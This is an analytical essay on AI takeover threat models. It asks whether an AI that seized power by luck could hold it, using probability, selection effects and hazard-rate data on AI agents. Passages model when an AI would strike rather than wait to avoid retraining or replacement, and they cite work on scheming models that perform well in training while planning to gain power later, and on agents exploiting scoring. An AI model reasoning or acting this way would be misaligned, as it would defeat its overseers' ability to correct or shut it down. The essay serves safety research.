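# Whether an AI that seized power by luck could keep it

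## What counts as a lucky takeover and as holding power

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain enough control that people can no longer correct or remove them by ordinary means, such as switching them off or retraining them. Most writing on the subject is about whether an AI could take over and how people might prevent it, with less about what the AI would need to keep control afterwards.

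The two questions are easiest to tell apart when an AI wins by chance. Suppose a thousand AI systems, in different companies and countries, each try to seize power. Their operators catch most of them within hours, a few get further, and all but one fail. The one that succeeds perhaps does so because it exploited a flaw the day before it was due to be repaired. That system would probably not succeed on a second try, but whether it could keep the power it now holds is a separate question.

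Several AI systems could attempt takeovers at around the same time. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that a war or natural disaster could improve many systems' odds at once, and that one visible attempt could prompt others, as latecomers hope to join the winning side or gain a share of power. The winner would then face its failed rivals as well as people.

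The *decisive act* is the step, or short series of steps, by which the AI gains the upper hand. A *lucky success* is one that the same AI would usually fail to repeat from the same starting position. *Consolidation* means turning a newly won position into one that opponents cannot reverse. *Sustained competence* is the ability to keep handling new threats and tasks after the decisive act.

The words "from the same position" matter because an advantage gained by accident can still be part of the starting position. In a 2014 online reading group on *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more capable than people, a commenter on Katja Grace's post *Superintelligence 7* (2014) offered the Spanish conquests in America as a case of overwhelming advantage. The commenter argued that a few hundred men beating an empire was no fluke, since it happened twice, under Cortés and then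 Pizarro. Another replied that the Spaniards owed a good deal to diseases they had spread by accident. Both can be right under the definition used here, because the Spaniards' immunity, though an accident of history, was part of the position they started from and would have been there on a rerun. Similarly, an AI that inherits a strong position is not lucky in this sense, but an AI that wins because one guard looked away is lucky.

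### Decisive strategic advantage and singletons

Bostrom's vocabulary has shaped most later discussion, and a lucky winner fits it awkwardly. In *Superintelligence* an AI has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The quotation comes by way of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

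An AI might then use that advantage to set up a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. A singleton can contain any number of members with their own goals. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

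In her summary of the book, Grace asks separately whether a project will get a decisive strategic advantage, which concerns its capacity to win, and whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton, which concerns what the winner has secured.

A lucky winner had no decisive strategic advantage before the decisive act, because from the same position it would usually have failed. Afterwards it may have one, thanks to whatever it captured, or it may not. This question rarely arose in the older literature. As Carlsmith observes, much of that literature assumes an AI that can take over very easily and by a wide variety of routes. Such an AI could presumably also handle a counter-attack.

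Some definitions are stricter. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, takes a decisive strategic advantage to mean having effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, and may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. These definitions already include much of what holding power requires, and one lucky win falls far short of meeting them.

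### Losing control, gaining it and keeping it

A "successful" takeover can mean that people lose control, that the AI gains control, or that the AI keeps control. Writers switch between these meanings, which causes much of the disagreement about lucky takeovers.

People can lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By that definition, disruption alone is enough for people to lose control. If an AI wrecks the software that moves food around a continent, people have lost control of their food supply, even if no machine is running it in their place.

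The same definition includes the word "reliably", so an AI that reached its goal once, against odds of a thousand to one, has gained a position but has not yet shown that it has control.

Whether an AI has kept the power it seized depends on when one checks. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who considers stealing $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. He counts it as failure if the police catch her later, and even success means going on the run under a new identity. The theft may therefore look like a success on the night the money arrives but not five years later. The dispute over lucky takeovers is about whether the AI would still hold power at the later date.

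Four cases show how the definitions behave.

An AI skilled enough to win nine times out of ten could seize power and then lose it a month later, when a freak solar storm takes down the grid it runs on. People would have lost control, and the AI would have gained it and failed to keep it, but the takeover would not have been lucky. The AI's fall would also be weak evidence about its competence. Any claim that AIs that take power by luck will lose it therefore has to be about odds, and a single collapse or survival would not settle it.

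An AI that seized power by luck might keep it for decades without much skill if its opponents were weak. They might be weak because the decisive act itself threw them into disarray, or because they were never organised and the only real obstacle was one well-guarded server. Whether an AI is competent at holding power always depends on who opposes it, just as a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

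A third AI cripples its opponents by releasing a pathogen or destroying the power grid, but its own hardware fails within weeks. The AI keeps no power, yet people may still have lost control for good. Chin and colleagues report that Bales, in a 2024 work on disempowerment, calls this sort of outcome incapacitation, in which AI systems undermine people's power to get what they want. Bales distinguishes it from domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people. The AI's collapse does not help people if its act was an irreversible step, meaning that they could not undo the main effect whether or not the AI survived.

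The hardest case is a group of AIs in which no member is in charge. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* distinguishes between an AI that could take over alone, a set of AIs that could take over by coordinating, and a set whose separate grabs for power would together disempower humans without coordination. The members of this last set might even be fighting one another. Takahashi describes a calmer version, an "ecosystem" of interdependent AI agents that people cannot shut down because too much of their lives depends on it, as with the internet and power grids today.

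If people can no longer correct or remove such a group, the group has taken over. It is not a singleton unless its members' shared values or rules amount to a single agency at the top, which Bostrom allows for. Any one member can lose power while the group keeps it, so even if a lucky winner would lose its place, people would not necessarily regain control.

### Competence against opponents and competence at upkeep

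Sustained competence covers two abilities, and an AI could have one without the other. The first is dealing with opponents by spotting sabotage, anticipating attacks and keeping rivals divided. The second is maintaining its supply of electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and everything needed to provide them.

Chin and colleagues draw on cybernetics (the study of feedback and regulation) to explain control. A system has to repeatedly sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene, with enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it. A worn-out electrical transformer and a saboteur both count as disturbances, although only the saboteur learns.

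A decisive act can remove an AI's need to hold off human opponents or its need to maintain its machines without human help, while leaving the other. An AI that killed everyone would have no human opponents, but it would also have no human workers to maintain its machines. It could keep them running only if it were what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, able to maintain and copy itself indefinitely with all people gone. An AI that ruled by blackmailing governments would still have those workers, but it would also face several billion potential opponents.

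An estimate in Bostrom's book seems to favour an AI that won by luck. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's notes on the following chapter, explains his "wise singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton that had them could go on to take over much of the accessible universe. The threshold appears to be low, since current human intelligence would pass, and so would some skill sets that are strong in only a few narrow areas.

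But the estimate depends much on its conditions. "Wise" means patient and savvy about existential risks, and "singleton" means internally coordinated and without opponents. The estimate is therefore about what an AI needs once it no longer has to compete with opponents. An AI that won by luck is in that situation only if its decisive act was extraordinarily thorough, and winning by luck doesn't make it patient or savvy.

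### The argument for collapse

The argument that a lucky winner would lose power can be reconstructed as five premises. No single author seems to have set out all five together, and some of the premises come from people who were arguing about something else.

1. The first takeover to succeed may owe its success mostly to luck, so that the winner lacks the competence to win reliably.
2. Holding power means passing further tests, and the winner can fail any of them.
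3. Opponents who survive the decisive act can exploit the winner's mistakes.
4. No single step ends the tests.
5. The winner cannot become competent in time.

If all five hold, the AI will probably lose its position. How soon depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the AI loses its position, given that it has held it so far.

The closest thing to an early version of this idea is a comment under Grace's post, in which a reader posting as TRIZ-Ingenieur imagined a hedge fund that secretly builds a self-improving AI, superhuman at trading and cyberattack. Other traders notice its advantage at once. The AI has had no time to learn how to influence politicians or counter every way of switching it off, and it provokes the whole world into a united effort to switch it off. This AI gets ahead through narrow skill rather than luck, but as in a lucky takeover, what put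 it ahead is different from what it would need to keep power.

Takahashi gives a more technical reason to think that opponents stay dangerous. To stay ahead of them, an AI has to predict what they will do, and the difficulty of many prediction problems grows much faster than linearly with the number of variables. The benefit of extra computing power is then generally only logarithmic, meaning that each doubling adds the same fixed amount. A slight edge in prediction therefore does not let an agent fend off every attack. Takahashi argues that an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other to do that.

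Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a guest section to Grace's post, doubted that small groups keep technological leads, because technologies usually spread and a small group with a head start still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A commenter objected that less might be enough, such as control of the major armies or the ability to steal wealth faster than the world creates it. The objection has some force, though an AI that relied on theft would give its victims a continuing reason to unite against it.

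The last two premises rule out two ways the AI could keep power even if the other premises were all true. One act could eliminate every opponent and leave the AI able to run without them, or the AI could improve faster than its opponents recover. The second possibility matters especially for a lucky winner. In the takeover story that *Superintelligence 8* summarises, the AI improves itself first, then prepares in secret, and only then acts openly, so it is already skilled before the decisive act. A lucky winner has acted early and has to learn while its opponents fight back.

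The opposing view is that some positions take little skill to keep, just as a fort's walls protect even someone who captured it by luck. Takahashi describes a scenario in which chance gives one AI agent a temporary, nearly decisive advantage in resources. The agent then makes enough progress before everyone else catches up to turn this into a full decisive strategic advantage, which makes the result of the accident permanent. Bostrom likewise thinks that an agency with a big enough technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up. He also thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. A commenter under Grace's post noted that an AI in power could leave rival AIs alone as long as it limited how strong they became.

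These are serious possibilities, but each has a condition. Takahashi's lucky agent has to make real progress while the others are catching up, which takes some competence. Bostrom's stable singleton needs security technology that works, and he says cryptography may make centralised control harder. Much depends on whether the AI gains the means of holding power in the takeover itself. An AI that captures a state with working mass surveillance, an obedient drone fleet and most of the world's advanced chips might keep power for a long time with mediocre skill. That skill may not be enough if it has to build those things itself while people are trying to shut it down.

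## How likely it is that the first success is luck

The argument for collapse starts by assuming that the first AI to take over may win mostly by luck. No AI has taken over, so nobody can count how often this happens, but simple probability shows what it would depend on.

### One step or ten

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a winner is skilled. In its odds form:

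odds that a winner is skilled = odds that an attempter is skilled × (success rate of the skilled ÷ success rate of the unskilled)

Suppose that 1% of the AIs that attempt a takeover are skilled, so the starting odds are 1 to 99, and that a takeover takes one step, which skilled AIs complete 90% of the time and the rest 50% of the time. Skilled AIs succeed 1.8 times as often, so a success raises the odds to 1.8 to 99, which is about a 2% chance that the winner is skilled. In 100,000 attempts, 900 skilled AIs and 49,500 unskilled ones would win.

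If the takeover instead needs ten independent steps, with the same success rates at each, the ratio is 1.8 to the tenth power, or about 357. Of the same 100,000 attempts, about 349 by skilled AIs and 97 by unskilled ones get through all ten steps, so the probability that the winner is skilled is about 78%.

Luck matters more than skill when one step decides everything and unskilled AIs have a decent chance at that step. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) points out that how much a success reveals about competence depends on the ratio between the success rates of high-quality and low-quality contestants, not the difference. In its example, 50% of high-quality contestants succeed and only 5% of low-quality ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a winner has a 91% chance of being high-quality. With success rates of 90% and 50%, that chance would be only 64%,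 although the gap is 40 percentage points instead of 45. One very hard step could therefore reveal as much about an AI as ten easier ones, if skill is what gets an AI past it. If the step is hard because it depends on chance, such as which night a guard falls ill, it is about equally hard for every AI and the ratio stays close to 1.

A lucky winner can also be competent. Even the skilled AI in the example gets through all ten steps only 35% of the time, so it would usually fail on a rerun, and its victory counts as lucky under the earlier definition. The argument for collapse works only if the winner is incompetent, which doesn't follow from its having been lucky.

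Ten steps may amount to fewer than ten tests if the same luck carries over between them. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms, each equally likely to have high or low skill. A firm's performance was its skill plus luck, and in every period new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When the simulation drew fresh luck every period, skilled firms made up a growing share of the industry. In another version, each firm kept the luck it entered with, drawn from a "long-tailed" distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common. The skilled share then rose at first but later fell back towards 50%, where it had started. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20, because lasting that long took extreme performance, which came mainly from extreme luck.

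Luck could persist through a takeover in the same way. If an AI finds by chance a flaw in software that all its targets use, that one discovery might get it through ten steps, which should then count as one step in the calculation.

Early success can also make later steps easier, which makes later successes weaker evidence of ability. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, by Denrell and colleagues, gives a two-round model in which a high-quality contestant wins the first round with probability 0.6 and a low-quality one with probability 0.4. A win brings resources that raise these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.595 in the second round. The first win raises the probability that the contestant is high-quality from 50% to 60%, but a second raises it only to 64%, rather than the 69% it would reach if the second round separated the two kinds as well as the first. Similarly, an AI that captured a data centre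 in its first step might gain enough computing power to get through later steps even if it were mediocre.

### Regression to the mean and the most extreme winners

Skill comes in degrees, and the usual way to allow for this is to write

outcome = skill + noise

where the noise is everything that would come out differently on a rerun. The economist Gary Smith explains the consequences with test scores. Someone who scores 90 on a test with an average of 50 might have an ability above 90 and have had bad luck, or an ability below 90 and have had good luck. Far more people have an ability below 90 than above it, so good luck is the likelier explanation, and her next score will probably be lower. This is regression to the mean. If skill and noise both follow bell curves and contribute equally to the spread of scores, the best estimate of her ability is 70, halfway back to the average.

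An AI that was the only one of a thousand to succeed would also be an extreme scorer, so its skill would probably be less exceptional than its victory, even if observers took the victory as a sign of strength.

InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth* describes a simulation by the economist Robert Frank in which skill made up 98% of each contestant's score and luck 2%. The most skilled contestant won only 22% of the time among 1,000 contestants, and only 6% among 100,000. This only weakly supports the first premise, because when luck counts for so little, whoever beats the most skilled contestant must also be very skilled.

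*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) reviews a 1977 model by the organisation theorist James March. In the model, repeated selection by the same criteria leaves survivors who are all skilled and nearly alike, so chance decides which of them rises further. Data on school superintendents in Wisconsin largely fitted the model, as their chances of promotion or dismissal did not vary from person to person. If the only AIs able to attempt a takeover were leading systems with similar training, luck might decide which one succeeded, but the winner would be about as competent as the rest.

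In March's 1991 model, firms compete for first place. As the number of competitors grows, the top performer is increasingly likely to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average. Firms with a low average have reason to take excessive risks, since they could not finish first otherwise. By this reasoning, many takeover attempts would favour an AI with a reckless plan.

*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) gives conditions under which the very best performers are less able, on average, than those just below them. In its model, as Liu and Tsay explain it, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early success feeds later success. Contestants differ less in merit than in the strength of this feedback. The most extreme results therefore come mainly from contestants with the strongest feedback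 and depend little on merit.

An example simpler than their model shows the mechanism. Half the contestants in a ten-round game are skilled and win each round with probability 0.8, while the others win with probability 0.5. For half of each group, the rounds are independent. For the rest, the result of the first round is repeated in the other nine. A contestant with nine wins must have played independent rounds, and has a 96% chance of being skilled. A contestant with ten wins probably had a first-round win repeated, and has a 64% chance of being skilled.

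Pop music seems to work somewhat like this. Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had charted between 22 and 30 had the best predicted results for their next single. Liu and Tsay give "Gangnam Style" by the Korean performer PSY as an example of an unrepeatable hit, which combined early luck with a lot of word of mouth.

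It's less clear that AIs would fit the model. AI systems of different generations may differ in ability far more than musicians do, in which case the winner would again tend to be among the most able. The part of the model about feedback seems easier to apply to AIs. Taking over the world from one foothold is about as extreme as a result could be, and an AI could hardly do it unless each gain made the next one easier.

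### Weak systems come before strong ones

Less capable AIs will exist before more capable ones, so they get the first chances to win by luck. For example, four generations of AI might arrive one after another, with takeover attempts that succeed 1%, 5%, 25% and 90% of the time. The table shows the chance that each generation produces the first successful takeover, depending on how many independent attempts it makes.

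| Chance of success per attempt | First to succeed, with one attempt per generation | First to succeed, with ten attempts per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 36% |
| 25% | 24% | 51% |
| 90% | 63% | 3% |
| (no takeover) | 7% | under 0.1% |

If each generation makes one attempt, the first AI to succeed is most likely to be one that can win reliably. If each makes ten, a weaker AI almost always wins first, and in about 97% of cases the first winner would usually fail on a rerun. That winner is seldom one of the weakest AIs and most often comes from the generation that succeeds one time in four, so a lucky first winner would probably be fairly capable and only somewhat short of winning reliably.

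The right-hand column depends on the ten attempts being independent, and attempts by copies of a single AI would not be. The copies would share the same knowledge and blind spots and would tend to choose the same plan, so if the plan was bad they would all fail. A thousand independent attempts with a 1% chance each would almost certainly include a success, but a thousand attempts by copies might be little more likely to produce one than a single attempt. Copies in different companies would still face different guards and software, so their chances would be partly independent. The truth is presumably between the two columns, and closer to the left one if a few models account for most of the AIs in use.

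Failures would also put people on guard. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a question posted on an online forum, raises the possibility of a failed AI plot that kills 100,000 people and hopefully makes everyone else more careful. Greater care would lower every later AI's chances, but it would probably hurt weak AIs most. For example, it might cut the success rate at each step from 90% to 60% for skilled AIs and from 50% to 10% for unskilled ones. In a three-step takeover, again with 1% of attempters skilled, the probability that a winner is skilled would then rise from about 6% to about 69%.

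Hockey offers a rough parallel. Denrell, Liu and Maslach found that Canadian players who reached the National Hockey League without early selection for the junior league scored more points and earned more than players the junior league had selected. In their model, success after a setback is especially good evidence of quality when the setback hurts weak contestants proportionally more than strong ones. For the same reason, an AI that took over after people had foiled several others would be less likely to owe its victory to luck. This assumes that people notice the failures. A botched attempt might look like odd behaviour on a server, in which case nobody would tighten security.

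### Whether AIs would strike early or wait

Weak AIs might also not try to seize power. An AI that estimated its own chances accurately would know that a premature attempt would probably fail and might prevent any later one, so it would behave well and wait. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), thinks this kind of patience is quite possible. He considers a goal-directed model, somewhat better than humans and aware of its situation, that developers train with standard methods on long real-world tasks. He estimates a roughly 25% chance that such a model would perform well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs.

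Patience among unskilled AIs changes the starting odds in Bayes' rule. In the one-step example, there were 99 unskilled attempters for each skilled one. If 90% of the unskilled held back, the probability that the winner was skilled would rise from about 2% to only 15%. If 99% held back, it would be about 65%. On these numbers, nearly all the unskilled AIs would have to hold back for the winner to be likely to be skilled.

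Waiting has its own dangers for an AI, however. Developers might replace it with a newer model or retrain it until it has different goals, and either would end its chances of getting what it wants now. Waiting therefore pays only if

chance of still being able to act later, with the same goals × chance of success later > chance of success now

If an AI has a 10% chance of seizing power now and would have a 90% chance in a year, whether it should wait depends on its risk of being replaced or retrained in the meantime. If that risk is 10% a month, it has about a 28% chance of lasting the year and a 25% chance of eventually succeeding, so it should wait. If the risk is 20% a month, it has only a 7% chance of lasting the year and about a 6% chance of eventually succeeding, so trying now is the better of the two options. A weak AI could therefore have good reasons to make an attempt that will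 probably fail.

*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* argues that AIs at roughly human level would often be in this position. They might exist only until their developers had finished testing them, and more capable AIs would be on the way, probably with different goals. An AI could leave the attempt to its successors if it expected them to share its goals, but developers might prevent that by making modest changes to each new model's structure and random starting point.

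Rivals add to the pressure to act early. If ten other AIs each have an independent 20% chance of taking over, and all of them try first, the probability that none succeeds is only 11%. An AI that expects this has little reason to spend a year on a better plan, even if all eleven would do better by agreeing to wait.

Some goals also make a takeover worth attempting when it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one 0. If the AI would get 60 by cooperating with people, an attempt makes sense only when the chance of success is above 60%. If it expects to get 1, any chance above 1% is enough. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that faces a possible shutdown and must choose whether to confront people. Confrontation would be irrational for an AI whose goals fully include human well-being,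 because seizing control would lower its own score. An AI that cares about nothing people would give it, and expects them to shut it down anyway, has almost nothing to lose. Developers may be able to reduce early attempts by giving AIs something to lose, but this would only work on AIs that believed the offer and had goals people could partly satisfy.

A short planning horizon can have the same effect as desperation. *Scheming AIs* points out that a model that cares only about its reward in the current training episode might still try to escape or take over to get that reward, particularly if the episode is long. Such a model would gain nothing from a better opportunity that came after the episode ended.

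Overconfidence is perhaps the most likely reason a weak AI would try to seize power. Training can make an AI well calibrated on tasks where it gets feedback, such as trading or writing code, but the AI cannot practise taking over the world and see how often it fails. So its estimate of its chances would rest on untested beliefs about how armies, governments and crowds would react. If many AIs made different estimates, the ones that overrated their chances would tend to act first.

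Denrell and Fang (2010) show in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that when a manager or entrepreneur correctly predicts a very unusual event, it can be a sign of poor judgement, because careful forecasters rarely predict such events and people who constantly predict them will sometimes be right. Likewise, an AI that seized power against long odds might well be one that habitually misjudges its chances. The effect would be weaker if only a handful of separate systems could try, since their estimates would vary less and there would be fewer chances for one of them to be both wrong and lucky.

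### Skill at winning and skill at holding

Even an AI that could reliably seize power might be bad at keeping it, because breaking into computer systems and governing a continent take different skills. *Why the tails come apart* observes that the people who are most extreme on a predictor are seldom equally extreme on the thing it predicts. Height goes with success at basketball, for example, but the tallest people are seldom the best players. An AI chosen for being extraordinarily good at seizing power would therefore probably not be equally good at keeping it.

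This loss comes on top of regression to the mean. Suppose an AI's result is four standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average attempter's. If results have a correlation of 0.7 with skill at winning, its expected skill at winning is 2.8 standard deviations above average. If skill at winning has a correlation of 0.5 with skill at holding, and the luck in the result is unrelated to skill at holding, its expected skill at holding is 1.4 standard deviations above average. If skill at holding follows a bell curve, about one attempter in twelve would be at least that good at it, and all of those except this AI failed to win power.

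Nobody knows how closely the ability to seize power correlates with the ability to keep it. In *Tips From the Top*, a set of studies with 8,693 adults, participants played a game after getting advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others, so skill at the game did not carry over to giving useful advice. The link between skills could be tighter for AIs. If an AI can seize power because it reasons and plans well, those abilities should also help it run what it has seized. But if it wins through one narrow talent, like the trading and hacking AI in the hedge fund story, its victory is weak evidence of what it could do next.

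A lucky win is weak evidence of any skill, so the correlation between skill at seizing power and skill at holding it hardly matters. The best guess is that the winner is about as good at holding power as a typical AI that would have tried to seize it. If a typical AI of the time could run a captured state competently, a lucky winner probably could too, and the first premise would be true but would give the argument for collapse little support.

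Willingness to gamble may be the main exception, because it could help an AI to win but harm it afterwards. A contestant that would otherwise lose has good reason to take wild risks, but an AI already in power has a great deal to lose from them. An AI that gambled only because its developers were about to replace it could stop once they no longer had the power to do so, but one that gambled because it overrated itself would probably keep gambling, and winning would make it even more confident.

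## Why holding power is a series of further tests

When many AIs attempt a takeover, only one has to succeed for an AI to gain power, but that AI then has to survive every serious threat to its rule. It might face a mutiny one month, a failing power station the next and then a cyberattack by a rival AI, and any of these could remove it from power.

Suppose an AI has a chance p of passing each of k independent tests. Then

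chance of passing at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of passing every time = p^k

With p = 0.5 and k = 8, the AI has a 99.6% chance of passing at least one test and a 0.4% chance of passing all eight. To have an even chance of passing all eight, it would need about a 92% chance of passing each one.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applied the every-time measure, called pass^k, to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The agents dealt with simulated customers of a shop or an airline and had to follow the company's rules. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its chance of completing a retail task in all eight of eight tries was under 25%. Researchers still use pass^k. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use software tools, scores them by it. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts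 the test to Southeast Asian languages, also divides pass^k by the single-try success rate, so that a perfectly consistent agent scores 1.

The formula p^k assumes that each test is an independent toss of the same coin, which is often wrong. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives results for GPT-5 on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

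The AI's chance of keeping power then depends heavily on whether the tests are alike. Suppose it always passes half of all kinds of test and always fails the other half. If it faces one randomly picked kind eight times, it has a 50% chance of passing every time. If the kind is picked at random each time, its chance is back to 0.4%. An AI in power would face both similar and different tests, since balancing an electricity grid is much the same job every day but a drought and a mutiny have little in common. Its opponents also wouldn't pick tests at random, and could try different kinds until they found one it always fails.

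### How quickly the danger has to fall

Threats don't come in batches of eight, so it is easier to work with the AI's hazard rate, here its risk of losing power per month. The chance that it still holds power at time T is

S(T) = exp(−total hazard up to T)

where the total hazard is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The hazard rate itself is roughly

challenges per month × chance of failing a challenge × chance that a failure is fatal

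For example, an AI that faces four serious challenges a month, fails one in eight, and loses power in one failure out of ten has a hazard of 0.05 a month. If the hazard stays constant, 55% of such AIs keep power for at least one year and 5% for at least five. The table compares this constant hazard with hazards that start at the same level and then fall. All of these rates are invented for illustration.

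| Hazard, starting at 0.05 a month | Last one year | Last five years | Last a century | Last forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 55% | 5% | almost none | none |
| Halves every 24 months | 60% | 24% | 18% | 18% |
| Halves every 6 months | 72% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Halves after 12 months, then after 24 more, then after 48 more, and so on | 66% | 34% | 6% | none |

In this model, an AI can hold power forever only if its hazard falls fast enough for the total over time to stay finite. In the bottom row, the hazard keeps falling towards zero, but so slowly that the total grows without limit and every winner eventually loses power.

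If the hazard halves at regular intervals, the total hazard over all time is the starting hazard times the halving time, divided by 0.69. A winner that starts with a hazard of 0.2 a month and halves it every six months has the same 18% chance of lasting forever as one that starts at 0.05 and takes 24 months to halve it. A lucky winner without much skill would presumably start with a high hazard, so it would have to reduce it quickly by destroying what its opponents could use against it or by becoming more competent.

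A small risk that never goes away also means that no winner keeps power forever. If the hazard halves every six months but levels off at 0.001 a month, about 20% of winners still last a century. That is longer than almost anyone lives, so an eventual fall is little comfort to people living under the AI. The claim that no winner lasts forever is much weaker than the claim that a lucky winner would soon fall.

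The average hazard in a group of winners can fall even if no winner becomes safer. Suppose half of all winners have a constant hazard of 0.02 a month and half have 0.2. The average starts at 0.11, but after a year most of the vulnerable winners have lost power, and the average among those left is about 0.04. An observer might conclude that AIs learn to hold power, when the average fell only because the vulnerable ones had dropped out of the group. The same selection effect makes historical coups hard to interpret and is central to a dispute about how AI agents fail.

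### Whether AI agents fail at a steady rate

No AI has held power over a country, so the closest measurements come from AI agents working on long tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. In METR's first study, in 2025, agents attempted 170 tasks, mostly in software. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 15 minutes at 80%.

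Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that results like these arise because an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)) of the 50% horizon, fairly close to the 0.25 that METR measured, given the noisy data. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a half-life of an hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute.

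Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human results fit a constant risk of failure over time less well. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant risk would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

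Hamilton (2026) tested the idea with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his own constant-hazard model was probably wrong.

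A hazard that declines this way still falls too slowly for any winner to keep power forever, because the total hazard (t/s)^κ grows without limit for any κ above zero. If a group of winners lost power along such a curve and half lasted one year, then 0.1% would last ten years with a constant hazard, 6% with a κ of 0.6, and 20% with the human value of 0.37.

It's also doubtful that Hamilton's curve shows agents getting safer as they go. Some tasks may be more dangerous than others throughout. The long tasks that agents complete would then be mostly the safe ones, and the hazard would seem to fall for the same reason as among the mixed winners above. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's and Hamilton's can't rule it out, however good the data.

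Zhao instead looks at repeated runs of the same task. If each task has its own constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task, because either way the agent has to survive two hours at the same hazard. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the second hour of the long task is easier than the first, so succeeding twice at the one-hour task is harder than succeeding once at the two-hour task. In METR's data, the strongest models were typically about as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests that the hazard rises as a task goes on.

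For each of the five strongest models in METR's older data, Zhao's 95% intervals exclude a constant or falling average hazard. In the newer data, the same holds for nine of the ten strongest models across all tasks, but for none when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with people. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued. If it isn't, the result may only mean that tasks get harder for AIs faster than they get longer for people. The paper is a preprint by one author, who had AI assistants do much of the mathematics and then checked it, so other statisticians should review it before anyone relies on it.

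Nobody can tell from this evidence whether an agent that has survived for a long time becomes less likely to fail, so anyone who expects a lucky AI's risk of failure to decline over time needs a reason other than the shape of these curves.

### Time horizons in 2026

AI time horizons have grown very fast. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* says that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of about five hours half of the time, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. Its writer had expected 24 hours by the end of 2026, and did not take the exact figure literally. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered the estimate after correcting a calculation error. If the horizon for 80% success is still about a quarter of the horizon for 50% success, it would be around three hours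 for Opus 4.6.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that METR had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate, for instance because the agent had exploited the scoring. However, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests, with great uncertainty, that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher.

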